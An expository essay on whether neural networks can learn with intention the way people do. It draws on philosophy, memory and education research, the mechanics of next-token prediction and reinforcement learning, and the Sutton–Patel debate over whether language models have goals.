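# Whether neural networks can learn with intention, as people do

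## What is intentional learning, and how does a language model learn?

Intentional learning is learning on purpose. The learner wants to know or be able to do something and directs effort toward that goal. People also learn a great deal while busy with something else, which psychologists call incidental learning. Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, get most of their knowledge in a third way, through training in which a computer adjusts billions of numbers until the program predicts text well.

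A student whose infection has come back after a course of antibiotics reads a chapter of a biology textbook to find out why. She skips the pages on cell walls and slows down at the word "resistance". She had thought her body had grown used to the drug, but according to the chapter, it was the bacteria that changed. She looks at the evidence, decides that the chapter is right, and closes the book. When a company trains a language model on the same chapter, the training program runs through the whole text, including the pages on cell walls, mixed in with thousands of unrelated documents. At each word, it compares the model's prediction with the actual word and adjusts the model to make that word a little more likely. Afterwards the model may well answer the student's question correctly, even though nobody was asking that question during training.

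### Two meanings of "intentional"

Philosophers use "intentionality" to mean the power of a mental state to be about something, rather than purpose, as the entry *Intentionality* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains. A belief about bacteria has it, and so does love for Anna Karenina, who never existed. The philosopher Franz Brentano brought the idea into modern philosophy in 1874 and held that all mental states, and only mental states, have it. Intending to do something is one of many states with intentionality, and the entry warns readers not to confuse "intention" with "intentionality."

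In the everyday sense, "intentional" means done on purpose. Bridewell's *Taking the Intentional Stance Seriously, or "Intending" to Improve Cognitive Systems* gives the examples of a person who intends to learn calculus and a person who deliberately spills someone's drink. The question of whether neural networks can learn with intention is about this everyday sense.

The philosophers' problem partly remains, since a plan to learn about bacteria has to be about bacteria. Anyone who denies that a network's states are about anything will also deny that it has plans. But we can still ask what a learner does when it learns on purpose, and look for the same things in a network, before settling what mental states are. The computer scientists Ram and Leake took this approach in *A Framework for Goal-Driven Learning* (1994). They argued that we can describe a learner in terms of goals and decisions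 without assuming that the brain has separate parts corresponding to those words, and without taking a view on how self-aware the learner is.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on intention distinguishes an intention for the future, the further intention with which someone acts, and doing something intentionally. The student has all three. On Monday she intends to read the chapter on Tuesday, and on Tuesday she reads it intentionally, with the further intention of finding out about her infection. But a person can have one without the others. Bridewell recalls the philosopher Elizabeth Anscombe's point that an action is intentional under some descriptions and not under others. Someone who knocks over a cup of coffee while reaching for a book reaches intentionally but spills the coffee unintentionally, all in one movement. Similarly, a pupil who intentionally fills in a worksheet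 on fractions may or may not be learning fractions intentionally.

### Learning as the goal and learning as a by-product

In *Intentional Learning as a Goal of Instruction*, Bereiter and Scardamalia (1989) define intentional learning as thinking that has learning as its goal, rather than thinking that happens to result in learning. They assume that any experience can lead to some learning. Someone who watches a film set in an exotic place, for example, learns a little about the place without trying to. Learning is intentional only if the person also thinks in ways that serve a learning goal. This depends partly on whether the situation leaves room for such goals and partly on the mental resources the learner brings to it.

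An observer cannot tell from behaviour alone whether someone is learning intentionally. Two students may listen to the same lecture or do the same set problems when only one of them has a learning goal. Enjoying the work is not the same as intending to learn either, since a learner may be fascinated by a mathematical problem for its own sake without wanting to understand the principles behind the solution. Bereiter and Scardamalia therefore prefer to distinguish learning *through* problem solving, where knowledge is a by-product of working on some problem, from learning *as* problem solving, where the problem is the gap in one's own knowledge.

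They illustrate this with a 1984 study by Resnick and Neches, in which children matched the steps of written arithmetic to moves with blocks. Some of the children went beyond the exercises and tried to work out why the written procedures work. Bereiter and Scardamalia interpret this as the children dividing their effort between the problems adults had set and problems about their own understanding that nobody had set. Resnick and Neches warned that their records could not establish what was going on in the children's minds, so the study is more useful as an illustration of the idea than as evidence for it.

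On this account, school often pushes children away from intentional learning. Pupils come to treat lessons as work to get through, and teachers have reasons to go along, since a finished page is much easier to check than an improved understanding. In one conversation Bereiter and Scardamalia reproduce, a pupil explains that the class is doing maps and has to finish the pages by Friday, when there is a test. Another expects that they will then get new workbooks on something else. Whatever these pupils learn about maps is incidental. Bereiter and Scardamalia accept, though, that effort on the task matters, and that pupils who do a well-designed task will probably learn something that suits the designer's purposes.

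That concession fits language models fairly well, because their designers set them the task of predicting text and they acquire knowledge by doing it. The comparison is limited, though, because the pupil at least has the goal of finishing the page, and researchers dispute whether a network has even that kind of goal.

Experimenters on human memory draw the distinction more narrowly. According to *Simultaneous Acquisition of Words and Syntax*, a study of language learning, intentional learning involves a deliberate effort to memorise new information, while in the incidental condition of an experiment, researchers generally don't tell people what they are supposed to learn or that a test is coming. Bereiter and Scardamalia's sense is broader, because their learner is trying to reach a state of knowledge, which may or may not involve memorising.

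Donovan and Bransford, in the *Introduction* to a National Academies book on teaching, write that people acquire much of their knowledge informally, but that mastering the accumulated knowledge of past generations requires intentional learning. This is plausible for people but looks doubtful for learners in general, since language models can now answer questions from across the university curriculum after training that, on the face of it, involves no intention to learn.

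### Five things an intentional learner does

The student with the biology chapter did several different things, and a network might manage some of them without the others.

Ram and Leake describe how a person can come to choose what to learn, using the example of a New Yorker who has $500 to spend on a first stereo and knows nothing about stereos. While planning the purchase, the buyer realizes that a good plan requires knowing which shops are good and how to compare the equipment. Each gap in knowledge becomes a learning goal, and the buyer chooses a way to pursue it, such as asking friends, reading magazines or even taking a machine apart. This kind of choice involves more than picking a topic. Bereiter and Scardamalia asked third-graders, sixth-graders and six adult graduates how they would use a free hour a week for learning. Most of the adults' statements about goals described a state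 they hoped to reach. One, for example, wanted to learn yoga in order to relax. The children usually named a subject or an activity. The comparison is rough because it includes only six adults, but the difference is worth remembering when a program is said to "select" its training data.

The student also related the chapter to what she already knew. Bereiter and Scardamalia tested whether children do this by reading them a passage that described harmful germs as creatures that mean no harm and just want to live quietly, eat and make more germs. Some children dismissed it as silly. Others noticed that it clashed with their picture of germs as attackers, and a few tried to reconcile the two. Pupils often do the opposite when they summarise a text, deciding whether to keep or drop each statement without relating it to anything else.

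Having a question of one's own seems to help with this. In the same research programme, some children said what they did not know about germs or dinosaurs before they heard a text on the subject. They then did more to rebuild their knowledge in response to the parts that related to their questions than to the rest. Since the children chose the questions, part of the effect may be due to their existing interest in what they asked about.

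She judged whether to accept what she read. This involves rejecting claims that do not hold up and taking the good ones seriously. Ram and Leake cite Gauld (1986) on students who learned new scientific beliefs but later often reverted to their old ones, because they had gone along with the new ones without real commitment.

And she worked on the material for a purpose, which decided where her effort went. In Bridewell's account, an intention is a lasting commitment that directs attention to what is relevant and lets people monitor how they are doing. If a programmer finds that she lacks the skills for a job, we expect her to learn something or get help. Bereiter and Scardamalia found that adults often planned to use feedback to revise their goals or methods. Children almost never did, even though they knew how to check whether they had learned something.

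Finally, the goal was her own. This condition is the hardest of the five to define, because a person can adopt a goal that someone else suggested. Ram and Leake point to evidence that people learn more from a computer-based course if it asks them questions, which in effect gives them goals. Bereiter and Scardamalia describe serious students who pursue learning goals in lessons that somebody else planned. It seems enough that the learner holds the goal while learning, uses it to guide the learning, and could revise it or give it up. A stricter test would rule out most schoolchildren. It would also rule out neural networks in advance, since any goal a network has will trace back to the people who built it.

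No human learner does all five all the time, nor should they. Ram and Leake note that a completely goal-driven reasoner would notice only what it was already looking for. Practised learners also do much of their learning by routine, and turn to deliberate problem solving when they hit an obstacle.

### Predicting the next token

A language model works with tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given a stretch of text, it produces a probability for every token that could come next. Those probabilities depend on the text and on the model's weights, which are the numbers inside the network that training changes. Everything the model retains from training is stored in these weights.

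Dupoux, LeCun and Malik (2026), in *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it*, treat this as one case of learning from observation, and their general recipe has only a few parts. Start with raw data and a rule that splits each sample into an input and a target. Add a loss, which is a number that measures how far the network's output is from the target. Training then searches for weights that make the loss small on average. For a language model the rule is to cut the text at every token. The input is everything before the cut, the target is the token just after it, and the loss is

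$$L = -\log p(\text{actual next token} \mid \text{tokens before it}).$$

The loss is zero if the model gives the actual token a probability of 1, and it grows without limit as that probability approaches zero.

Suppose the chapter contains the words "the bacteria became resistant". After "the bacteria became", the model gives "extinct" a probability of 0.5 and "resistant" a probability of 0.2. With natural logarithms, the loss is −ln 0.2, or about 1.61. The training program now works out, for every weight, whether a slight increase would raise or lower this number, and moves each weight a small amount in the direction that lowers it. That is a gradient step:

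$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{old}} - \eta \nabla L,$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights and $\eta$ sets the size of the step. If "resistant" has a probability of 0.3 afterwards, the loss has fallen to −ln 0.3, or about 1.20. In practice each step averages the loss over a large batch of text, often millions of tokens, so the chapter shares its steps with whatever else is in the batch.

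The formula uses nothing from the chapter except which token came next. It has no term for whether a sentence is true or whether anyone needs to know it. The sentence that answers the student's question counts for no more in the average than an equally long one about cell walls. Prior knowledge does affect the step, which starts from the current weights, and these already hold the effects of earlier text. Experiments are needed to find out how closely that resembles a student relating new claims to old beliefs.

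### The stages of training, and the prompt

In pretraining, developers first apply this procedure to a very large and varied collection of text. The resulting network can continue almost any kind of document. In finetuning, they train it further on a smaller set of texts chosen for some use, such as examples of helpful answers to questions. Often the loss is exactly the same and only the data differ. Dupoux and colleagues see this two-stage approach as the field's response to the standing problem that the data a system handles in use differ from the data it was trained on. They call it a step in the right direction that still takes a lot of human work and isn't guaranteed to succeed.

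Reinforcement learning replaces the target text with a reward. The network acts, something scores the result, and training makes the actions that led to high scores more likely. Formally, the aim is a policy, a rule for choosing an action in each situation, that on average earns the largest total

$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

Here $r_0$ is the reward for the first action, $r_1$ the reward for the second and so on, and $\gamma$ is a number below 1 that makes later rewards count less. In a language model, the situation is the text so far and the action is the next token. The reward may come only at the end, from a rating of the whole answer or a check on whether a mathematical solution is right. In this stage the model writes the text it learns from, so its behaviour affects what it is trained on, although people still supply the problems and the scoring.

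All three stages change the weights, but in-context learning does not. A user can paste the biology chapter into the prompt, the text that the model receives, and ask why an infection might come back after antibiotics. The model can use the chapter in its answer and correctly apply an unfamiliar term that the chapter introduces. The weights are the same after the conversation as before it. Software can save notes and add them to later prompts, but this puts the information in the context, not in the weights. Dupoux and colleagues write that deployed models learn "essentially *nothing*", which is right about weights but too strong about what a model can do within a conversation.

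The student had a question in mind while she read, and she remembered the answer afterwards. A language model usually has only one of these at a time. If the chapter and the question are both in its prompt, the model keeps nothing afterwards. It does keep something from being trained on the chapter, but no question directs that training.

### Who makes the choices

Dupoux and colleagues say that current systems have their learning "outsourced" to human experts, and compare the process to an assembly line of engineers and data scientists. This accurately describes how language models are usually made. People decide which text to collect and what to filter out. They may use a program for part of the sorting, but they choose its criteria. Dupoux and colleagues also point out that a network that learns from observation has no built-in way to decide what data would be useful to get next.

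People decide the order of training too. They put pretraining before reinforcement learning and commonly shuffle the documents within pretraining, so a chapter on antibiotics may come before or after the one explaining what a cell is. They also choose the loss and the reward, which determine what counts as improvement. Between runs, engineers look at the results and change any of these choices themselves.

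Dupoux and colleagues compare language models with children. A toddler with a new toy may poke at it, watch another child use it, follow an adult's instructions or stop and daydream about it, and she switches between these without anyone managing the change. The researchers are proposing a new architecture to close this gap, so they have an interest in making the contrast sharp, and they have not yet built it. In their design, a controller would determine when the system learns, from what and in which way. They want the controller's basic rules to be fixed in advance, as they think evolution has fixed them in animals, so even on their view a child does not choose the rules by which she chooses. But she does have a selection process that runs inside her while she learns, which a language model in training ordinarily lacks.

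The difference is easiest to see in when the learning stops. The student stopped when she knew why her infection had come back, whereas engineers usually plan the length of a pretraining run beforehand, based on their computing budget and the amount of text they have. They may change the plan if the loss on text held back from training stops falling.

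## Does the intention to learn change what people learn?

Psychology courses have taught for decades that intending to remember something makes no difference to how well people remember it later, as long as they think about what it means. This is surprising, because it seems obvious that the student with the biology chapter learned it better for knowing what she wanted to find out. If the courses are right, a network without intentions may lose little, provided its training leads to the right kind of processing.

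### Surprise memory tests

Experimenters compare intentional with incidental learning by showing two groups the same words and warning only one that a memory test will follow. Both groups also do a small "orienting task" on each word, so that people who expect no test still have a reason to attend to the words.

Hyde and Jenkins used orienting tasks in this way in *Differential Effects of Incidental Tasks on the Organization of Recall* (1969). In a version they published in 1973, people saw 24 words for three seconds each. Some rated how pleasant each word was, while others checked whether it contained an "e" or a "g". Those who rated pleasantness later recalled 68 percent of the words if the test was a surprise and 69 percent if they had expected it. For the letter checkers, the figures were 39 and 43 percent. Changing the task changed recall by more than 25 points, while announcing the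 test changed it by four at most. The task also mattered when it changed from word to word. In *The effects of cued orienting tasks on the free recall of words*, Till and Jenkins found that people recalled more of the words they had rated for pleasantness than of the words in the same list whose letters they had counted or checked.

*Levels of Processing* (Craik and Lockhart, 1972) offered a general framework for such results. Someone reading a word can attend to how it looks, how it sounds or what it means. Craik and Lockhart proposed that memory is a by-product of this analysis, and that it lasts longer when the analysis is "deeper", which roughly means more concerned with meaning. In their framework, the intention to learn helps only when it leads people to process the material more deeply than they otherwise would.

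*Depth of Processing and the Retention of Words in Episodic Memory* (Craik and Tulving, 1975) reports ten experiments that tested the idea. In one, 24 students thought they were in a study of perception and reaction speed. They heard a question, saw a word for a fifth of a second, and pressed a key for yes or no. The question was about the word's typeface, what it rhymed with, or whether it would fit into a given sentence. Afterwards, the students unexpectedly had to pick out the 60 words they had seen from a list of 180. When the answer had been yes, they recognised 15 percent of the words from the typeface questions and 81 percent of those from the sentence questions.

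The students also took longer over questions about meaning, so they might have remembered those words better only because they had spent more time on them. Craik and Tulving ruled this out with a complicated task about a word's form, which took longer than an easy question about its meaning but still led to worse recognition. Their theory had more difficulty explaining another result. Students answered "no" to the sentence questions just as quickly as "yes", but later recognised only 49 percent of the "no" words. When a word fits the sentence, the reader can join the two into one memory more fully than when it doesn't. Craik and Tulving concluded that memory depends on how richly people connect a word with other things, as well as on whether they process its meaning. They also admitted that "depth" is a risky explanation, because a psychologist can always call a well-remembered event deeply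 processed after the fact.

Intention did help in another comparison in the same paper. Twenty students answered the questions without expecting to recall the words, and another twenty answered them after being warned of the recall test. The warned group recalled significantly more words, especially those that appeared twice, although they answered no more slowly. Craik and Tulving suggested that these students had kept thinking about the words after answering. This explanation fits the theory, but it means that people may do useful processing beyond what an orienting task requires.

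### Lists in which only some words matter

In all these comparisons, a person tries to remember either every word or none. The student wanted to learn only some parts of the chapter. *Intent Matters* (Popov and Dames, 2023) tested something closer to her situation. In most of its eleven experiments, people judged every word on a list, for example by deciding whether the object it named was larger than a soccer ball, and the colour of a border showed them which half of the words they also had to remember. After the last list, the researchers asked them to recall all the words, including those they only had to judge.

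Two of the experiments compared this mixed design with the traditional one. Each list had 32 words, and the colour appeared only after the judgment, so people couldn't judge the important words more carefully. One group had to remember half of the words, another all of them, and a third did not know about the test. The table gives the percentage of words people recalled from the last list.

| Experiment and design | Words people tried to remember | Words people only judged |
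|---|---|---|
| Size judgments, both kinds of word in one list | 31.4 | 7.7 |
| Size judgments, separate groups | 15.6 | 13.2 |
| Judging words with scenes, both kinds in one list | 40.8 | 14.4 |
| Judging words with scenes, separate groups | 23.9 | 21.2 |

With separate groups, intention makes almost no difference, as in the classic result. In the mixed lists, it makes a difference of about 25 points.

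Popov and Dames think that intention strengthens memory in both designs and that the traditional one hides this. In many models of memory, a word comes to mind if

$$s + c > T,$$

where $s$ is the strength of the memory for the word itself, $c$ is the strength of its link to the occasion on which the person saw it, and $T$ is a threshold. Judging a word's meaning raises $s$. Trying to remember the word leads to further processing, which raises $c$.

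Suppose, with made-up numbers, that $s$ is 3 for every word, and that $c$ is 3 for words a person tried to remember and 1 for the others. In a mixed list she has to use one threshold for every word. If it is 5, she recalls the words she tried to remember, which total 6, and misses the others, which total 4. Someone who only judged the words, and finds that all her memories of the list are weak, can lower her threshold to 3.5 and recall them. But words from earlier lists or elsewhere may then come to mind too.

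In an experiment with separate groups, people who had not expected a test recalled about 16 percent of the words, as did people who had expected one. But those who had not expected it also came up with an average of 1.8 words that had not been on the list, compared with 0.7 in the other group. Popov and Dames reanalysed an older experiment by Oberauer and Greve and found that people who had not expected a test recalled about as many words from earlier lists as from the list they were supposed to recall.

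A threshold cannot explain the whole table, though. People who tried to remember words recalled twice as large a share in mixed lists as in lists where every word counted, but they had half as many words to remember. They recalled about five words either way (31.4 percent of 16 and 15.6 percent of 32). So in a mixed list, people who intend to learn also direct their limited effort to the words that count. In the size experiment, people in the mixed condition recalled 18 percentage points more of the words they needed than the group that expected no test, and between five and six points less of the rest. Research on directed forgetting, in which experimenters tell people to forget some of the items, has found a similar tradeoff. According to *Selective remembering and directed forgetting are influenced by similar stimulus properties* (2022), when only some words are important, people remember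 those better, and the others worse, than people who try to remember everything.

The 25-point difference may overstate the effect of intention, because mixed lists exaggerate many kinds of contrast. McDaniel and Bugg (2008), in *Instability in memory phenomena*, reviewed many cases in which people remember unusual or bizarre items better in mixed lists, but the advantage disappears or even reverses when a list contains only one kind of item. People may also have taken "you need not remember this" to mean "forget this". Popov and Dames argue against this reading because active forgetting takes effort and should slow the next response, whereas their participants were slower after the words they had to remember.

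A better measure of the effect is a test where a threshold cannot help. Popov and Dames showed people each word again and asked where on the screen it had been. People chose the right one of four places for 55 percent of the words they had tried to remember and 42 percent of the others, and the gap was equally large when separate groups did the two tasks. But people who had only judged a word's size had no reason to think about its position. In the next experiment, everyone judged how often they might meet the object in a particular scene, and later had to pick out that scene from three pictures. This time the figures were 67 and 63 percent, with only moderate statistical evidence for a difference. The two tests are not quite alike, but most of the advantage seems to have disappeared when everyone had a reason to connect the word with its setting.

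Craik replied in 2023 that intention helps only some people on some memory tasks, and that it adds nothing when the orienting task already prompts the best possible processing. Dames and Popov (2023), in *Intent Matters for Memory, Most of the Time for Most People*, accepted many of Craik's points but argued that what people do when they try to remember is usually more effective than thinking about meaning alone. Both sides attribute the benefit to processing, but they disagree about how often an orienting task leaves room for improvement. Intention sometimes adds no detectable benefit. In *Is Novelty Detection Important in Long-Term Odor Memory?*, for example, telling people about the test in advance made no significant difference to their memory for smells and pictures.

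### Knowing the subject and having a purpose

Word lists are useful for isolating an intention to memorise, but the student wanted to understand the chapter. What she could learn from it depended on what she already knew about bacteria, and prior knowledge can matter a great deal even when everyone tries equally hard.

Bransford and Johnson (1972), in *Contextual Prerequisites for Understanding*, read people a passage about a procedure that involves arranging things into groups, possibly going somewhere else if the facilities are lacking, and taking care not to do too much at once. The sentences are simple, but the passage is baffling unless one knows that it is about washing clothes. People who learned the topic beforehand recalled an average of 5.8 of the passage's 18 ideas, compared with 2.8 for those who never learned it and 2.7 for those who learned it only after hearing the passage.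 All the listeners knew how laundry works, but this knowledge helped only when it was active while they were taking in the passage.

In *Taking Different Perspectives on a Story* (1977), Pichert and Anderson varied the reader's purpose instead. Their story describes two boys who skip school and spend the day at one boy's home. It mentions a coin collection, a side door that is never locked, a leaking roof and a damp basement. Some people read it as a burglar would, and others as a home buyer would. Readers were more likely to learn the details that mattered from their own perspective, and more likely to still remember them a week later.

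The would-be burglars may have taken in the roof even though they didn't recall it. In Anderson and Pichert's follow-up, *Recall of Previously Unrecallable Information Following a Shift in Perspective* (1978), people read the story from one perspective, wrote down everything they could remember, and then recalled it again from the other perspective without rereading it. The second time, they recalled about seven percentage points more of the details that had just become important. People who kept the same perspective showed no such gain. In interviews, participants' accounts suggested that the new perspective had given them new categories to search through, such as everything a buyer would worry about.

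A purpose can therefore affect memory both during reading, when it influences which details a person stores well, and during recall, when it influences which stored details she can find. The seven-point gain is modest, and a purpose adopted later clearly doesn't recover everything, but readers had kept some information that was of no use to them when they read it. The student may likewise remember something about cell walls if a later question calls for it, even though she was looking for something else.

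### Explaining a text and choosing examples

The burglar and the buyer differ in what they look for. People who learn on purpose also do more with what they find, such as explaining it to themselves. In *Eliciting Self-Explanations Improves Understanding*, Chi, de Leeuw, Chiu and colleagues (1994) tested how much this helps. Fourteen eighth-graders read a 101-sentence text about blood circulation and, after each sentence, explained aloud what it meant to them. Ten others read the same text twice without being prompted to explain it. Scores rose by 32 percentage points for the explainers and 22 for the others between tests given before and after the reading.

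An explanation of this sort supplies a step that the text leaves out. A reader who learns that the wall between the two sides of the heart has no openings can infer that blood must take another route from one side to the other. If her picture of the heart is wrong, she may notice when she makes that inference. The students who explained the most all arrived at a correct overall picture of the circulation. This is weaker evidence than the comparison between the groups, because able students may both explain more and learn more. The explainers also spent longer on the text, and the groups were small.

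The researchers asked the students to explain after every sentence, so the students did not decide to do it themselves. Whatever they gained came from the explaining. Teachers regularly rely on students learning from explanations they were asked to give. But the experiment provides little evidence of what the students would have done alone, when they would have had to notice for themselves that a sentence needed explaining.

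Choosing what to look at next is harder for someone else to do on a learner's behalf. Imagine learning the rule that separates small circles from large ones, when the boundary could be anywhere between sizes 0 and 1. Each example comes with its correct category. A learner who always asks about the middle of the range that is still uncertain halves that range each time, so after five examples its width is 1/32, or about 0.03. With $n$ examples at random sizes and a boundary that is equally likely to be anywhere, the average width is

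$$\frac{2}{n+2},$$

which for five examples is about 0.29. Random examples often fall far from the boundary, where the learner already knows the answer.

Good examples are only part of the advantage, however. In *Is It Better to Select or to Receive?* (2014), Markant and Gureckis had people learn to sort shapes that varied in two features. Some people chose which shapes to learn about, some received shapes at random, and some received the exact sequence another participant had chosen. When a single feature determined the category, those who chose their own shapes learned better than both other groups, even though the people who received another participant's choices had seen the same shapes with the same answers.

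Markant and Gureckis argue that choosing examples helps because learners can test their own hypotheses. Someone who suspects that the boundary is at 0.6 asks about a shape close to 0.6, and the answer helps her judge whether she is right. The same example is less useful to someone who suspects a boundary at 0.3 or a rule about the other feature. Choosing could also increase attention or motivation, but we would expect that to help with every kind of rule. Choosing brought no comparable benefit when the category depended on a combination of both features, probably because people found it hard to form the right hypothesis and so to pick examples that tested it. Choosing examples helps most when the learner already has a good idea of what the answer might look like.

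### Patterns that people learn without trying

Babies learn a great deal before they can form a plan to study anything. One of their problems is to find the words in speech, which has no reliable pauses between words. In *Statistical Learning by 8-Month-Old Infants* (1996), Saffran, Aslin and Newport played infants two minutes of synthetic speech consisting of four nonsense words, such as "bidaku" and "padoti", in random order and without a break. The only clue to where a word ended was how well one syllable predicted the next:

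$$P(Y \mid X) = \frac{\text{frequency of } XY}{\text{frequency of } X}.$$

Within a word, the probability of the next syllable given the current one was 1, because "da" always followed "bi". At the end of a word it was about 1/3, because any of the three other words could follow.

Afterwards, the infants heard either the words or other strings of syllables over a loudspeaker, for as long as they kept looking towards it. They listened for 8.0 seconds on average to the words and 8.9 seconds to strings with the same syllables in a new order, which suggests that the new order surprised them. In a second experiment, infants also distinguished the words from strings that had occurred in the speech but crossed a boundary between words. They learned to make these distinctions from two minutes of listening, without a task, reward or instructions.

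Older learners can do this while busy with something else. In *Incidental Language Learning* (1997), Saffran and colleagues had adults and children of six or seven colour a picture on a computer while similar speech played in the background. Nobody told them to listen. After about 20 minutes, both groups chose the right words 59 percent of the time in a test where guessing would give 50 percent. After a second session, the children reached 68 percent and the adults 73 percent. Other animals also learn without an obvious reason to, as Edward Tolman's rats did while wandering through a maze without any reward.

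Estimating the probability of the next syllable from the last one is a simple version of what a language model learns to do, although the model uses much more context. So next-token prediction has a counterpart in the part of human learning that needs no intention. But the infants learned only which syllables go together, not what a word meant, let alone whether a claim was true. A listener can accept that "da" follows "bi" without rejecting any of her beliefs.

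Adults can also learn word meanings from context. In *Learning new word meanings from story reading*, adults learned invented new meanings for familiar words either from stories or through deliberate training, with the same number of exposures to each word. They learned more from the training, but there was some evidence that they forgot less of what they had learned from the stories. The two methods differ in several ways besides intention, so neither result shows the effect of intention alone. For example, a story may give learners more to connect a new meaning with.

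### What intention adds to the processing

*Forget For Now, but Remember Later* (Dames, Popov and Oberauer, 2026) found that holding a word in mind and working on it helped people remember it later, but wanting to remember it later had no separate effect. People saw lists of seven words, and a signal after each word told them to remember or forget it for a test a few seconds later. On a much later test, they did better on the words they had kept in mind for the first test, whether or not they had known that the later one was coming. In the last experiment, the researchers asked people to drop certain words for the moment but remember them for later, and to do the opposite with others, but people could not do it.

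This agrees with the other experiments. When Craik and Tulving found a benefit from announcing the test, they attributed it to further thinking, and Popov and Dames agree that intention alone does not improve learning. In their experiments with separate groups, the people who expected a test took longer over each judgment, so they were evidently doing some extra processing. This could also explain the small advantage that remained when everyone had to connect the words with scenes. All of these results can be explained by what learners do with the material, without a separate effect of intention.

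Intention still matters when nobody else is directing the learning. In the laboratory, an experimenter who asks for pleasantness ratings or explanations has already chosen a useful kind of thinking and applied it to exactly the material that the test will cover. The student at home with her textbook has to do this herself, and her own question determines where she slows down and what she checks. Someone else could prompt each of these steps, but they would have to know what she believes and what she is trying to find out. Without that knowledge, they could leave her in the same position as the people who received another participant's examples, who had all the right information but in an order that suited somebody else's questions.

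This makes a network's lack of intention less decisive, because training could in principle produce the same useful processing without it, just as an orienting task does for people. The choice of which processing to apply to which material is harder to replace, because in people it depends on a question and beliefs that change as they learn.

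## Is predicting the next word a goal?

A pupil who fills in a worksheet about maps just to get it done by Friday has a goal, even if it isn't to learn about maps. A language model in training may have no goal at all. The training program adjusts the network to reduce its prediction error, but that doesn't mean the network is trying to do anything. Researchers and writers have argued about this since 2025, often using "goal" to mean different things.

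A *training objective* is the number that a training program raises or lowers by changing the weights, such as the loss on the next token. A *task goal* is a result that a trained model works toward while doing something, such as a computer program that passes its tests. We can look for a task goal by checking whether the model picks steps that lead to the result, notices when they fail and tries others. A *learning goal* is knowledge or skill that a learner is trying to gain, and it guides what the learner studies and when the learner stops. The student who wants to know why her infection came back has a learning goal, while the pupil with the maps has only a task goal.

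### Sutton's case against prediction

Richard Sutton, a computer scientist at the University of Alberta and a founder of reinforcement learning, thinks that large language models have no goals. In *Richard Sutton*, a September 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, he starts from the computer scientist John McCarthy's definition of intelligence as the computational part of the ability to achieve goals. Patel suggested that a language model does have a goal, which is predicting the next token. Sutton answered that a goal has to be about changing the world, and that predicting text doesn't change it: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them."

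The formulas for the two kinds of training show what he means. Pretraining looks for weights $\theta$ that minimise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim D}\left[-\log p_\theta(x)\right],$$

where $x$ is a text from the collection $D$. The weights affect the probability of the text but not which text comes up. Reinforcement learning looks for weights that maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x \sim p_\theta}\left[R(x)\right],$$

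where the model has written $x$ itself and $R$ is the reward. Suppose again that the model gives "extinct" a probability of 0.5 after "the bacteria became". In pretraining, the next word is "resistant" anyway. In reinforcement learning, the model writes "extinct" half the time and gets whatever reward that leads to.

Sutton argues that because language models lack a goal, their outputs cannot be right or wrong, whereas in reinforcement learning the right action is the one that brings reward. He also rejects the common view that pretraining gives a model a useful "prior", a first guess that experience can improve. A first guess has to be about something one can check, and in his view language models have no such ground truth. So he also thinks a model in use cannot learn from its conversations, since nothing in them shows what the right response would have been.

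His first step is too strict. An astronomer who tries to predict an eclipse doesn't influence the moon, yet she has a goal. Intentional learning, as Bereiter and Scardamalia define it, requires this kind of goal, since the learner is trying to change what she knows. Sutton's own view allows for such goals, because he would like part of an agent's reward to depend on how much better it understands its environment. But the astronomer can also act on her goal by checking her calculations or getting a better telescope, whereas a network in pretraining cannot choose another text or return to a sentence it predicted badly. That is a better reason than Sutton's for denying that the network has a goal.

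The claim that nothing is right or wrong is also too strong, because pretraining does have a standard, the token that actually comes next. About a week later, Patel, in *Some thoughts on the Sutton interview*, argued that imitating text is simply reinforcement learning with episodes one token long. The mathematics supports him up to a point. Let the model choose a token at random according to its probabilities, and give it a reward of 1 if the choice matches the text and 0 otherwise. Its average reward is then $p$, the probability of the actual token, and the gradient of that reward is

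$$\nabla p = p\,\nabla \log p.$$

Ordinary pretraining follows $\nabla \log p$. For any single token, the reward version pushes the weights in the same direction but takes a smaller step. If "resistant" has a probability of 0.2, the step is a fifth of the size.

The guess has no effect on what comes next, however, and it is judged only against what somebody wrote. If the textbook contains a mistake, predicting the mistake counts as success. Patel accepts this, but he thinks it matters more whether imitation helps a model learn from real tests later, and he says it plainly does. Reinforcement learning could not have taught a network to solve hard mathematics problems from scratch, because the network would hardly ever have produced a right answer to reward. On this view, training without a goal can still prepare a network to pursue one.

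### Surprise, self-correction and mathematics

In the interview, Sutton also said that a chatbot has no expectations about how people will respond to it. Patel replied that, if asked, it will predict what the user might say next. Sutton agreed that it would answer but said it would not be surprised, meaning that it would not change if something else happened. Patel objected that next-token prediction consists of making a prediction and then updating on the surprise. Sutton answered that the next token is what the model should say, not how the world responds.

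That answer is only partly right, because pretraining text includes both sides of many conversations, and the loss covers the replies too. But Patel's objection applies only to training, since in ordinary use the weights don't change, however strange the user's reply is.

Patel also pointed out that a model can change course without new weights. While working on a mathematics problem, it may try one approach in its chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before answering, then write that the approach is wrong and try another. Sutton did not discuss the example and repeated that models make no changes based on what happens. If changing what the model does next counts as such a change, the example contradicts his claim. The example is also decent evidence of a task goal, because the model compares its progress with the result it needs and switches methods, which is much of the role intentions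 play for people in Bridewell's account. It provides little evidence about learning goals, since the weights don't change.

Patel then suggested that models that had reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad had the goal of getting the problems right. Sutton conceded that such models can have the goal of finding a proof, and that people in some way give them that goal. He still objected that mathematics is a special case, because a system can compute the consequences of mathematical assumptions but has to learn the consequences of actions in the physical world from experience. This difference may well limit which goals a model can reach, but it is not an argument that language models cannot have goals.

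### How a model was trained and what it does

Scott Alexander thinks that much of the debate mistakes a fact about training for a fact about the trained model. In *Next-Token Predictor Is An AI's Job, Not Its Species*, a 2026 essay on his blog Astral Codex Ten, he compares next-token prediction with evolution. Evolution selected people for survival and reproduction, but someone doing a sum isn't thinking about either. People can even act against what evolution selected them for, as a monk does when he takes a vow of celibacy.

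Alexander says that between evolution and thought there is another level, at which the brain learns largely by predicting what it will sense next. A child may have learned addition partly because it helped predict the teacher's next word after "three plus three is", but someone who adds three and three is just adding. Similarly, training a network to predict the next token can produce any internal process that helps with that prediction.

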